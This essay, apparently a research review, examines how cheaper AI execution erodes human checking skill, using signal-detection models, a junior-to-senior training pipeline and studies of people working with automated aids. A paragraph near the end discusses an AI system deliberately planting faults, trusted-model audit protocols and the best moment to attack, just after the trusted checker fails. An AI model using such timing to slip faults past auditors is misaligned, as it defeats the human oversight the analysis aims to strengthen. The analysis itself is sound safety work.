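Gan's model predicts two effects of cheaper execution. The immediate one is a shortage of checking. Suppose software can check 20% of a company's outputs automatically, and its staff have time to check half of the rest. Together they check 60% of the outputs. If AI doubles the number of outputs and the staff stays the same size, the share checked falls to 40%.

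The effect is delayed because, in the model, junior workers learn to judge outputs by producing them and become senior only after a fixed number of years. Suppose a company has 100 senior reviewers, loses 3.3% of them each year and replaces them with juniors who have ten years' experience. If it halves its junior hiring in 2026, it will still have 100 seniors in about 2036. The number will then fall towards 50, reaching 75 around 2057. Once the company notices a shortage, it will need another ten years to train replacements.

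Any model in which juniors become seniors predicts that fall in numbers. More distinctively, Gan also predicts that each senior will be a worse judge, because AI did the work that would have taught them. He calls the pipeline prediction untested because his data end in 2025, before the affected juniors could have become senior. Employment grew more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations from at least 2012, with no detectable break after 2022. The trend is therefore little evidence about AI's effects, and none about whether doing execution work trains people to evaluate it.

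Other models disagree about which practice matters:

| Model | How people become skilled | What the shop would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | By doing execution work | Juniors writing code themselves |
| *The Capability Transfer* | By working unaided on tasks the AI can't be trusted with | Juniors handling unusual payment failures alone |
| *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* | By working jointly with experts | Juniors and seniors building payment code together |

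*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm in which practice on work that AI already does well builds only "fluency the tool already supplies". As AI improves, juniors have fewer tasks to learn from, so the firm must reserve some hard tasks for them and accept lower quality. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices who carry out routine tasks and learn by seeing how an expert turns them into a finished product. An extension also lets people learn through independent innovation.

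These are assumptions about learning, and none of the three models tests them. The shop could test them by randomly assigning new developers to the three kinds of practice for the same number of hours, then comparing how well they find planted faults. Ordinary coding exercises might be enough if Gan's broad version is right, but would largely waste the developers' time if the version in *The Capability Transfer* is right.

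### Whether people and checkers add up

The reserve model's additive formula requires independent evidence. If the reviewers and the checker both rely on the same incorrect description of how refunds work, they will miss the same faults. If each has a d′ of 2 and their errors are independent, together they could catch 88% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only about 75% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same danger when one AI system checks another. If both systems fail in the same ways, the share of work that seems to have passed a check can hold steady while the work's true quality falls.

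People also have to combine the evidence well, and experiments suggest that they do this poorly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and compared the results with seven strategies. These ranged from ideal weighting of the evidence to crude rules such as tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed. Performance came closest to the two least efficient strategies. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could reach 95.5% with such an aid by weighting the evidence ideally, but only 86.5% by tossing coins, which is worse than the aid's 93% alone.

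People seem to use automated aids less efficiently when the aids are more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people used an aid almost ideally when it was little better than chance, and very inefficiently when it was reliable. *Leaving money on the table* (2026), an experiment with 127 people, likewise found the largest shortfalls with the most reliable aid and the hardest task. It attributes these shortfalls to people relying too little on the aid, the opposite of automation bias. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similar inefficiency when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face.

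The simulated 99.3% is therefore probably too high for a real team with an equally good checker. This objection applies less to the reserve calculation, which concerns what people can detect when they have no checker to combine with their own judgment.

### Whether skill replaces the checker or adds to it

The conclusion that better checkers discourage skill depends on the two being substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less valuable. In the model, they are always substitutes if reviewers flag more than about 2.3% of sound outputs. If reviewers flag fewer, skill and a better checker can each make the other more valuable, but only while the organisation catches fewer than half of its errors. This is because reviewers with so little evidence clear almost everything, and more evidence of either kind helps them start flagging faults. Even at these lower rates, a better checker discourages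 investment in skill if it could catch at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence.

Real tools may not follow the formula. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. A diagnostic aid helped the novices but brought the certified screeners no clear improvement. This looks like substitution, but the evidence that the aid affected the two groups differently was weak (p = 0.060), and the additive formula also predicts a smaller gain for experts. An aid with a d′ of 1 would raise someone at 1.32 to 1.66, but someone at 2.31 only to 2.52. The study may have been too small to detect the experts' gain.

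The face-matching experiment in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* shows why experts can still be worth having. The algorithm alone was right 95% of the time, and people using it did no better on average. But 74 participants matched or beat it, 15 of them with perfect scores. Those 74 had been right 85.7% of the time without help, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Eight of those who scored exactly 95% had corrected both of the algorithm's errors but overturned two of its correct answers, because they didn't know when to trust it.

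If skilled reviewers gain more from a checker than novices do, an organisation with a better checker has a reason to train its people more. It could test this by comparing how reviewers of different ability perform with and without the checker. If the gain in d′² rises with unaided skill, the model's warning about better checkers may not apply.

### Failures that nobody notices

The reserve calculation starts when the organisation recognises that the checker has failed. Software can compile normally when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so an organisation could keep releasing changes without knowing they were unchecked. Suppose it gets ten faulty changes a week and has the strongest checker in the simulation. About one fault gets through every 14 weeks while the checker works, but almost eight get through every week after it fails. If nobody notices for a month, about 30 faults get through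 before retraining begins.

People who have stopped practising may also be slow to notice when something needs checking. Osano argues that students who hand all their work to AI fail to develop this ability. And if an automated checker fails because the code has become unfamiliar, the reviewers may not be familiar with the code either. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing people on the kinds of cases they would face during an interruption, since scores on ordinary cases could overstate their reserve of skill.

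An AI system that deliberately introduced faults would be harder to guard against. Some proposed safeguards use a trusted AI model to choose suspicious outputs for people to audit, on the assumption that an audit always exposes an attack. In Gan and Gan's model, the chance that it does depends on the auditors' skill. An attacker would do best to attack just after the trusted model failed, when the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5% of errors. A minimum standard that always holds offers more protection than a policy that minimises average losses. But catching 99% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate would require a capability of 15.5, and an attacker could still choose a kind of fault that the organisation had never tested for.

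### What requires an answer key

Nearly all of the model's quantities come from tests that somebody has to mark.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What is possible without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Detection target and acceptable false-alarm rate | The organisation chooses them | Everything |
| Baseline evidence | Test people without the special training | Nothing |
| Human capability | Test reviewers without the checker and subtract the baseline | Nothing |
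| Checker's contribution | Test reviewers with and without it, and test it alone | Nothing |
| Rate of skill loss | Repeat the unaided tests | Nothing |
| Effect of practice and training | Compare changes in scores with records of practice | Counting the hours |
| Time until new training helps | Look up how long trainees take to become competent | Counting the months, but not confirming their competence |

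Existing research can't supply the missing numbers, because the studies of pilots and colonoscopies didn't measure how fast people lose the ability to catch a machine's errors. Planted errors alone can't supply them either, because d′ also needs a false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of the errors planted in a set of flood plans. After subtracting the same baseline of 0.25, her capability depends heavily on how many sound plans she would have flagged:

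| False-alarm rate | d′ | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.49 | 5.93 |
| 20% | 1.68 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The city could still use the model for part of her job. It could take water balances that engineers had already verified, plant wrong river flows in half of them, and measure both rates. Repeated tests would show how quickly she lost the skill and how much practice would preserve it. The results would apply only to water balances. The city couldn't calculate d′ for her ability to notice that the plan had left out higher quay walls, or that the city had asked about the wrong kind of flood, until someone assembled enough cases with agreed answers.
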